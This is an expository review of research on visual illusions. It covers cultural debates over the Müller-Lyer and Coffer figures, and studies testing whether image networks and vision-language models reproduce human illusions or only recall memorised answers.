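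The wavy grid is good evidence that Baumgartner's mechanism can't produce the spots on its own. The retina may still contribute, since every signal that reaches the cortex has passed through it. The grid also doesn't confirm the cortical explanation, which needs its own tests. The retinal account lasted so long partly because it fitted the original figure well, including the missing spot.

### The Müller-Lyer figure and the carpentered world

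The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length. One ends in arrowheads, and the other ends in fins that spread outwards. Most people see the line with the outward fins as longer. According to Gregory, outward fins look like the far corner of a room, while arrowheads look like the near corner of a building. If a far edge and a near edge take up equal space in a person's view, the far one must be longer, so the person's vision enlarges it.

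If people learn this from buildings, those who grow up with few square corners should see a weaker illusion. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world. People from Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, seemed hardly to see it. Segall and colleagues concluded that "carpentered" surroundings could strengthen or even produce the illusion. Their study became a leading example of how culture might affect basic perception.

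The most direct evidence against this comes from children who had never seen buildings clearly. In *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015) tested nine children aged 8 to 16 who had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons in India replaced the lens of one eye, and the children wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, every child judged the line with outward fins to be longer, in every version of the figure. They also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer.

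Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who had helped to popularise the cultural explanation, objected that the sample was tiny, the measure crude, and the children's earlier sight uncertain. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reply that nine children are enough when all nine agree. If the children were guessing, this would happen on a single question only once in 512 times. The parents had noticed the children's blindness within months of birth, and any remaining sight was probably limited to light, dark and movement close to the eyes.

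The simple choice doesn't show how the children made their judgement. They may have compared the whole figures, since the one with outward fins is longer overall, but some theories explain everyone's Müller-Lyer illusion in much the same way. The result is therefore still strong evidence that the illusion doesn't require years of looking at corners, but it doesn't measure how strong the illusion was.

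Amir and Firestone add several other arguments. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines chose the one with outward fins, although they had grown up in a transparent tank with only gravel and plants. The illusion also appears with curves or dots in place of straight lines, and it occurs by touch. The line with arrowheads had to be about 30% longer to feel equal, compared with 28% for the visual version. People blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do, so seeing buildings can't be necessary for the touch version, although learning through touch might still contribute.

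Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure distances in outdoor scenes. They found that the physical source of a line with outward fins tended to be longer than that of a line with arrowheads. This tendency appeared in natural scenes and was no stronger in scenes with buildings. The finding counts against carpentry as the special cause, but not against learning, because people could learn the same regularity from hills and trees. Amir and Firestone think it more likely that evolution built the regularity into vision.

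They also found serious problems in the original data:

- **Surroundings.** Only the Zulu and San participants lived mostly in round houses or simple shelters. The Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows but saw a very weak illusion, while the Zulu saw a slightly stronger one than average.
- **Exclusions.** Segall and colleagues removed people whose answers looked confused or biased, including some who chose the line with outward fins every time. In some groups, they removed more than half. With everyone included, the Zulu result would have been closer to the Western ones.
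- **Testing.** Many of the researchers relied on interpreters, and one admitted to an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers.
- **Other studies.** In 1905, W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling people in India than among the English. A later South African study found a stronger illusion among rural Xhosa people than among urban ones.

These problems make the link with carpentry unconvincing, but they don't show that the illusion is equally strong everywhere. Amir and Firestone mainly argue against the claim that culture creates the illusion. The weaker claim, that surroundings strengthen or reduce a tendency people already have, is harder to rule out with evidence from animals or newly sighted children, because both could see the illusion even if that claim were true.

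### Rectangles or circles

Newer research has found large differences between groups on other figures. The Coffer illusion is a pattern of short lines in which you can see either rows of rectangular panels or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, by Ivan Kroupin and colleagues, reports that 97% of participants in the US and UK saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first.

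Kroupin and colleagues extended the comparison in *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, which also includes people from a growing Namibian town. They again found large differences, even on figures such as the Café wall that researchers had assumed everyone sees the same way. They argue that these results are evidence against the limited role Amir and Firestone give to culture. The Café wall result is also hard to reconcile with Gregory's classification. If the illusion comes from contrast signals in the retina, it is unclear why village life would change it. Experience may alter how those signals are processed, or the groups may have understood the question differently.

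In the Guardian article *Can you see circles or rectangles?*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth compares the two sides and suspects that the answer is more complicated than either suggests. They can both be right, partly because they study different kinds of perception. The two Müller-Lyer lines are equal, so anyone who sees one as longer is wrong. The Coffer figure contains both circles and rectangles, and the question is which people notice first. Amir and Firestone themselves accept that culture may affect other parts of perception.

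The cause of the differences is also uncertain, because rural Namibians and city dwellers in Britain differ in schooling, familiarity with printed pictures and experience of being tested, as well as in the shapes around them. According to PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, a large study found no evidence that literacy affects whether people see illusions. The study's author, Falk Huettig, said that this raises questions about some other reports of cultural effects. But this finding doesn't explain why the Himba and Western results on the Coffer figure are almost exact opposites, a gap far too large to be chance.

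A better test of the effect of surroundings would compare people who moved from the same villages to a town at different ages. If early exposure to rectangles matters, those who moved as small children should see rectangles first more often than those who moved as adults, even after the same number of years in town. Researchers would also need to match the two groups for schooling and familiarity with pictures.

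For now, the Müller-Lyer evidence suggests that people can have the illusion without having seen buildings, and the Coffer evidence suggests that something about how people live affects which shapes they see first. Neither shows a defect or special property of the eye. Showing one would take an experiment that changes the signals from the eye but leaves the rest of the process alone, as the mortar test for the Café wall is meant to do.

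## Testing whether models share human illusions, and how far the comparison holds

Corney and Lotto's networks had no eyes, yet they misjudged figures much as people do. Such networks are an appealing way to study where illusions come from, although a network may make the same mistake as people for a different reason. A model trained on text about illusions may only be repeating what people say about them.

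### Image networks

In the Rotating Snakes illusion, rings of blue, black, yellow and white segments seem to turn although nothing in the picture moves. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, tested the illusion on PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frames of a video. They trained the network on about five hours of footage from cameras that people wore on their caps during a day at Disney World. Then they gave it 20 copies of the still picture and measured the movement between the frames it predicted next.

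The predicted rings turned in the direction that people see, including each ring in a picture of four where some seem to turn clockwise and others anticlockwise. The network predicted hardly any rotation in a control picture with the same colours in a symmetrical order, which people also see as still. The researchers took this as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and learns from its errors.

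Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the result. People also see rotation in a greyscale version of the figure, but the network predicted none. Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten new networks with the same architecture and videos but different random starting points, and these varied widely in whether they showed the illusion. None of them predicted rotation in the greyscale version, and training on greyscale videos didn't change this.

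The illusion therefore depends partly on chance in training, so learning to predict video isn't enough to produce it reliably. The mechanism may also differ from the human one. In some theories, the brain processes bright or high-contrast parts of the pattern sooner than the rest, but Kirubeswaran and Storrs found no simple delays of this kind inside the network.

*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) is more favourable to predictive coding. It describes new patterns, designed with a predictive network, that people also see as moving. Predicting new illusions is a harder test than reproducing a famous one, although the same pattern can still fool people and networks for different reasons.

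Networks that classify photographs can also respond to illusions in a way that resembles human vision. In the scintillating grid, white discs sit where grey bars cross on a black background, and people see dark smudges inside the discs. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) darkened the discs step by step and measured how far a network's internal response moved from its response to white discs. In most control pictures, the distance kept growing. In the grid, it peaked at a medium grey and then shrank, so black discs produced a response closer to that for white discs than medium-grey discs did. The effect was weaker when the bars were wavy, and on average it was absent when there were no bars. The human illusion also weakens in both cases.

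The grid result could arise because the discs blend into the bars. On a scale from black (0) to white (1), the effect peaked when the grey discs were at 0.45, nearly matching the bars at 0.5. Sun and Dekel drew a thin, light border around each disc to keep it visible. Discs on wavy bars should blend in just as much, so blending probably isn't the whole explanation.

In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024) trained eight networks on tilted bars, then tested them on level bars that look tilted to people. The networks tended to classify these as tilted too. Their internal responses to real and illusory tilt were most alike in the early layers, which the researchers compare to the first visual areas of the brain.

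The gloss experiment is the most informative of these because it compares two ways of learning from the same images. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, generated 10,000 computer images of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some matte, under six kinds of lighting. Ten networks learned without labels, by compressing each image into ten numbers and predicting its pixels. Ten others learned from images labelled glossy or matte. A simple classifier could distinguish glossy from matte surfaces more than 99% of the time using either kind of network.

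Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces. Predictions from the networks trained without labels accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 40% for the networks trained with labels. The label-free networks also matched the ratings better than the surfaces' true reflectance did, because they predicted cases in which a surface's shape or lighting misleads people. Both kinds of network saw the same images, so the images alone can't explain the difference. The labels or the architecture could, because the networks differed in both. The images never passed through a lens or a sensor, so neither can explain the errors.

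### Models that have read about illusions

Vision-language models raise a new problem because the web has many copies of the Müller-Lyer figure, with explanations that the lines look different in length but are equal. A model that answers "the top line looks longer" might be comparing the lines, or it might recognise the figure and repeat the explanation.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) showed how easily models can respond to an image's resemblance to a famous illusion rather than to what the image shows. Ullman made look-alikes of ten famous illusions that contained no illusion, such as lines that really differ in length and an unambiguous duck. The three strongest of the eight models he tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, labelled most of the look-alikes as illusions. When he added the words "in the following visual illusion" to the question, they did so for nearly all of them.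 They also labelled some of the plain control pictures as illusions.

Ullman thinks it more likely that the models were matching each picture to similar ones from their training than that they shared the failures of human vision. Those models are now old, but later tests face the same problem. Researchers have four main ways to deal with it:

| Picture | Example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
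| Reversed figure | Swap the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure, so that the other line should look longer | A fixed preference for answering "top" |
| Control | Remove the fins | An answer based only on the general layout |
| Real difference | Keep the fins but make one line longer | A memorised answer that the lines are equal |
| Unfamiliar figure | Use an illusion that hardly anyone has written about | A memorised description of that figure |

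None of these tests is enough alone. A model that has learned the rule "the line with outward fins looks longer" would pass the test with reversed figures without representing any difference in length.

### Inverting the cues

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions. They altered each figure so that the correct answer changed, for example by making two equal circles differ in size. As controls, they made versions of both the original and altered figures without the parts that cause the illusion. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?". The table shows the percentage of correct pairs for four of the models.

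| Model | Classic figure | Altered figure | Control for the classic figure | Control for the altered figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5 seemed to see through the classic illusions, but it almost always gave the same answer for figures where that answer was no longer true. It averaged 48% across the two kinds of figure, close to most other models, so reporting only the average would have hidden the problem.

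The controls help to separate the effect of memory from that of poor perception. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 points on pictures that looked like famous illusions, about twice the 44-point drop on the controls. Sun and colleagues call this effect memory override. But part of the problem is more general, because GPT-5 missed about half of the real differences even without the illusion's parts. It also did worse on the controls as the alterations became stronger, which is puzzling because stronger alterations should be easier to see.

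Sun and colleagues use the ratio of the two drops to diagnose other models. A ratio well above 1 suggests memory, and one well below 1 suggests weak vision. But Haiku 4.5 and the small Qwen model have low ratios for different reasons. Haiku did about equally well on both kinds of illusion figure, while Qwen did badly on both. Diagnosing a model therefore requires all four numbers.

On illusions of size, instructing GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered figures by 64 points and lowered its score on the classic ones by 84. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5 could see the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But a model that switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would produce much the same result. To distinguish these explanations, you would need to give the instruction with the controls too and check whether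 the model still recognises equal lines as equal.

Newer models can do much better with help. In a competition based on this problem, Zha, Wang and colleagues scored 90.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 on a mixture of original and altered figures (*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, 2026). They first edited most of the pictures to weaken the illusion. To compare two circles, for example, they cut them out and laid one over the other, so that a difference in size left a visible ring. The model could therefore use visual evidence when the comparison was easy, but the editing made the comparisons so much easier that the score is weak evidence of how the model sees the original figures.

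### Asking what is true and how it looks

Eiji Watanabe, who led the 2018 study of Rotating Snakes, has since tested how much models' answers depend on the question. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, including reversed figures and controls. Watanabe asked eight questions about each drawing. One was about the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). The other seven asked how the picture looked and gave different amounts of information, from a false statement about the lines to the illusion's name or the true answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking off and on, gave 460,800 answers.

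For the 13 illusions whose questions offered a choice between two sides, such as "top" and "bottom", Watanabe also calculated how often a model chose the illusion's side, counting only answers that named a side. A model that always answered "top" would score 50%, because the reversed figures move the illusion to the other side.

| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers when told the truth and asked how it looks | Share of side answers that chose the illusion's side, when told the truth |
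|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 55% |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 85% |

People also keep seeing an illusion after they learn the truth, so the second and third columns look like human vision. For Sonnet with thinking on, 16 of the 25 illusions had an effect that depended on the picture. Sonnet also resisted false information when an illusion was present. For example, if the illusion favoured the top line and Sonnet was told that the bottom line was slightly longer, it still tended to answer "top". On control pictures, about 84% of its answers matched what it had been told.

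But the low numbers in the first column don't show that the models compared the lines. In all the illusion drawings, the correct answer was that the lines were equal, the grey patches matched, or nothing was moving. A model that only remembered how these illusions work would also answer correctly, as GPT-5 did on the classic figures. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control pictures, where the models detected nearly all of them in most settings. So it is still unclear whether Sonnet would detect that one line really was longer with the fins attached.

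Both models gave the illusion answer for five figures even when the illusion had been removed. They reported a spiral in a version of the Fraser figure without the twist that creates it, movement in altered versions of two motion illusions, and a triangle in a Kanizsa figure with its corner pieces turned outwards. In these four cases, they seem to have recognised the figure and given the answer that usually goes with it. The same seems true of Haiku on the fifth figure, Rotating Snakes. Sonnet also said that the rings in the control version turned, but with thinking on, it named the direction predicted by the pattern in the real illusion 99% of the time. To do this, it must have used details of the picture, although it could have combined them with a rule it had read about.

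The failures are evidence that Sonnet wasn't simply reciting from memory what people see in well-known figures. If it were, it should have given the usual answer for the Ponzo illusion, which is famous, but its answers didn't follow the figure's converging lines at all. Watanabe says his data can't distinguish a model that sees an illusion from one that has learned how people describe it.

### A figure that the models couldn't name

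An obscure figure avoids part of this problem. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture with a short line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 dots down the right edge. The line slopes upwards at 23.5 degrees from the horizontal, and the question is which dot it would hit if extended. The answer is the top one, but only six of 131 people got it right when counting from the top.

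Watanabe and colleagues asked people and five models for the dot's position twice, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. They combined the two answers into an index:

index = ((position from the top − 1) + (11 − position from the bottom)) / 2

The index is 0 for a correct pair of answers and 10 for the largest possible error. The last row of the table shows the result for a hypothetical model that always answers "5", which wasn't part of the experiment.

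| | Average position from the top | Average position from the bottom | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |
| Always "5" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five models erred in the same direction as people. They probably weren't remembering this particular figure, because four of them failed to name it in 80 attempts, though three of those four usually recognised classic illusions. The fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, could hardly name the classic illusions either, so its failure to name this figure is only weak evidence that it didn't remember it. That weakness matters because the researchers studied the workings of this model.

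To find out where the error arose, they first examined Qwen's image encoder, which passes its output to the language model. They trained linear regressions, known as probes, to estimate the line's angle and the correct dot from the encoder's output for 68 similar pictures. On average, the probes were off by 2.2 degrees for the angle and 0.6 of a position for the dot, whereas the model's answers were off by four to six positions. The test was fairly easy because each angle appeared in four versions of the picture, and probes tested on one version had been trained on the other three. Even so, the encoder clearly preserved the angle, and the error probably arose later.

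The researchers then examined the language model's 64 layers with the logit lens, a method that estimates what the model would output next if it stopped at a given layer. When they started the model's answer with "The line would hit the", "1" became the most likely digit in layers 35 to 45, with a probability of about 40–50%. By the last layer, it had dropped to 4%, and "5" was the most likely at 29%. When the answer started with "The topmost dot is the", "1" remained the most likely and ended at 94%.

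Changing the prompt did little to remove the error. The model's average answer from the top stayed between 5.1 and 5.5 when the researchers named the illusion, told it to ignore prior knowledge, or made it reason about the picture step by step. They also tried 390 introductions, such as asking it to imagine being a sniper or an octopus, or looking through dense fog, but none brought the answers closer to the top. The error almost disappeared only when they told the model the correct answer.

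Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models may absorb human biases from people's descriptions of images. A 1968 study found that people tend to see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are. If this bias affects how people describe pictures in general, a model could learn it without ever seeing this figure. Watanabe and colleagues think the middle layers of Qwen have the right answer and the late layers replace it with what a person would report.

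The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the model doesn't work out where the line goes and answers with a number near the middle of the range. The positions of a single dot, counted from the two ends, must add up to 12. Sonnet's averages add up to only 8.3, so its two answers usually pointed to different dots. Both Qwen models averaged close to 5 whichever end they counted from, almost exactly as in the last row of the table. A habit of answering "5" would persist when the prompt changed, just as a perceptual bias would. Such a habit doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which consistently pointed to a dot near the bottom, or Gemini, whose averages fit a single dot slightly below the middle.

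The evidence from the middle layers is ambiguous for a related reason. The correct answer is 1, which is also a likely default when a model is about to produce a number. The other prompt doesn't resolve this, because a model can complete "The topmost dot is the" without using the picture. If the line pointed to dot 8 and "8" rose in the middle layers, that would be much stronger evidence that a correct answer was overwritten.

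A better figure would also distinguish a human-like bias from a habit of choosing the middle. In the current figure, the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every error goes in the same direction. The researchers recommend putting it in the middle in future experiments. Guessing the middle would then give the correct answer, while a bias toward the horizontal would shift the answer down for a rising line and up for a falling one.

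Even if the models passed that test, the bias might not come from human descriptions. Few captions mention where a line would end up if extended, and the language model itself could distort angles. You could test this by training two copies of a model on the same pictures, one with human-written captions and the other with captions that software generated from exact coordinates. If the researchers are right, only the first copy should have the bias.

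### Comparing a model with a sense organ

An illusion can be evidence about a person's eyes because everything that person has seen came through them. A vision-language model's training pictures, by contrast, come from a huge number of cameras, and many are drawings or screenshots that never passed through a camera. A quirk of one kind of lens is therefore unlikely to explain a mistake the model makes on every version of a simple drawing.

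The way nearly all cameras record colour is a better candidate. Manufacturers design them to record it in three bands, roughly as human eyes do, and photographers and software adjust the results until they look right to people. If a model judges colours as people do, part of the resemblance may come from the human eye by way of the camera. One researcher told Scientific American that a model's human-like colour judgements mean our own almost surely come from simple exposure to data. The camera's design weakens that claim, because the data may already have contained the human tendency.

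Models also receive pictures differently from people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that human vision is sharp and colourful only at the centre of gaze, while a digital image may be equally sharp everywhere. In three of Watanabe's four settings, the models' reports of spots in the Hermann grid depended on the picture. But people see no spot at the crossing they are looking at, and a model without a centre of gaze can't reproduce that effect. The human and model illusions may therefore have different causes.

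Researchers can test what the eye contributes by adding a model of it to a network, as hearing researchers did with a simulated ear. Firestone describes an experiment in which researchers put a model of the retina in front of several image networks, then searched for alterations that made all of them label a cat as a dog. These alterations added dog-like features that people could see, and people who saw the picture only briefly also tended to call it a dog. This suggests that part of the difference between people and networks comes from the eye rather than from later processing. But the alterations also had to fool several networks at once, which could make them more dog-like even without the retina model. To isolate the retina model's effect, researchers would need to compare these alterations with ones that fool the same networks without it.

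Similar mistakes can also come from different processes. People see the snakes turn most strongly when their eyes jump from place to place, and some theories attribute the illusion to small eye movements. PredNet received 20 identical frames, with no equivalent of eye movements. Its illusion shows that a system can make this mistake without eye movements, but not that they are unimportant in people. Agreement on a few famous figures also doesn't show that people and networks fail on the same ordinary pictures, which error consistency measures.

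### Critics and defenders of networks as models of vision

The question of how strong the evidence from shared errors is belongs to a wider dispute about whether neural networks are good models of human vision. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object that the case for neural networks rests largely on prediction. The networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and predict people's errors better, but they may do so using different features from those people use. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that test specific hypotheses by changing one thing at a time.

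*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Error Statistics, 2026) describes a network that seemed to classify figures as people do until researchers swapped the positions of the parts, so that what had been above was now below. People changed their answers, but the network didn't, because the parts alone had been enough to get the right answers in training. The article also quotes critics who complain that peer review rewards experiments designed to highlight similarities between models and people. The Rotating Snakes research partly supports this complaint, because the first result was real but looked much less human after tests with a greyscale figure and ten more training runs.

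Firestone warns against the opposite mistake of reading too much into differences. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does in a given test). Some image networks confidently label meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo, which looks very unlike human vision. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who also had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

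Firestone suggests that mixed results on illusions may likewise arise because a network is doing a different task from the one researchers intended. Watanabe's results fit this well, because the same model gave almost no illusion answers when asked about facts but mostly illusion answers when asked about appearances. Fair tests can also confirm that networks and humans differ. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found that neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain the failure. Those were early networks, so the result doesn't apply to current vision-language models.

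Some researchers defend networks as a way of building models, even if no current network is right in detail. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue in their reply to Bowers and colleagues that networks offer a framework for studying many aspects of cognition together, without ignoring individual findings. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), Linsley and Serre accept more of the criticism. They find that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks get larger and more accurate, but think that better data and learning algorithms can correct this. The gloss experiment gives their view some support, because two kinds of network that learned from the same images differed greatly in how well they predicted human errors.

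Buckner adds, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that critics often measure networks against an inflated idea of what people can do. In the figure with the 11 dots, for example, all five models failed to choose the top dot, which was the correct answer, but so did about 95% of the people tested. Anyone who assumed that people would answer correctly would have mistakenly counted the models as unlike people. Watanabe's study of 25 illusions has no human participants and takes the expected answers from earlier research, so it can't show whether people would see the illusions in his new drawings, or how strongly.
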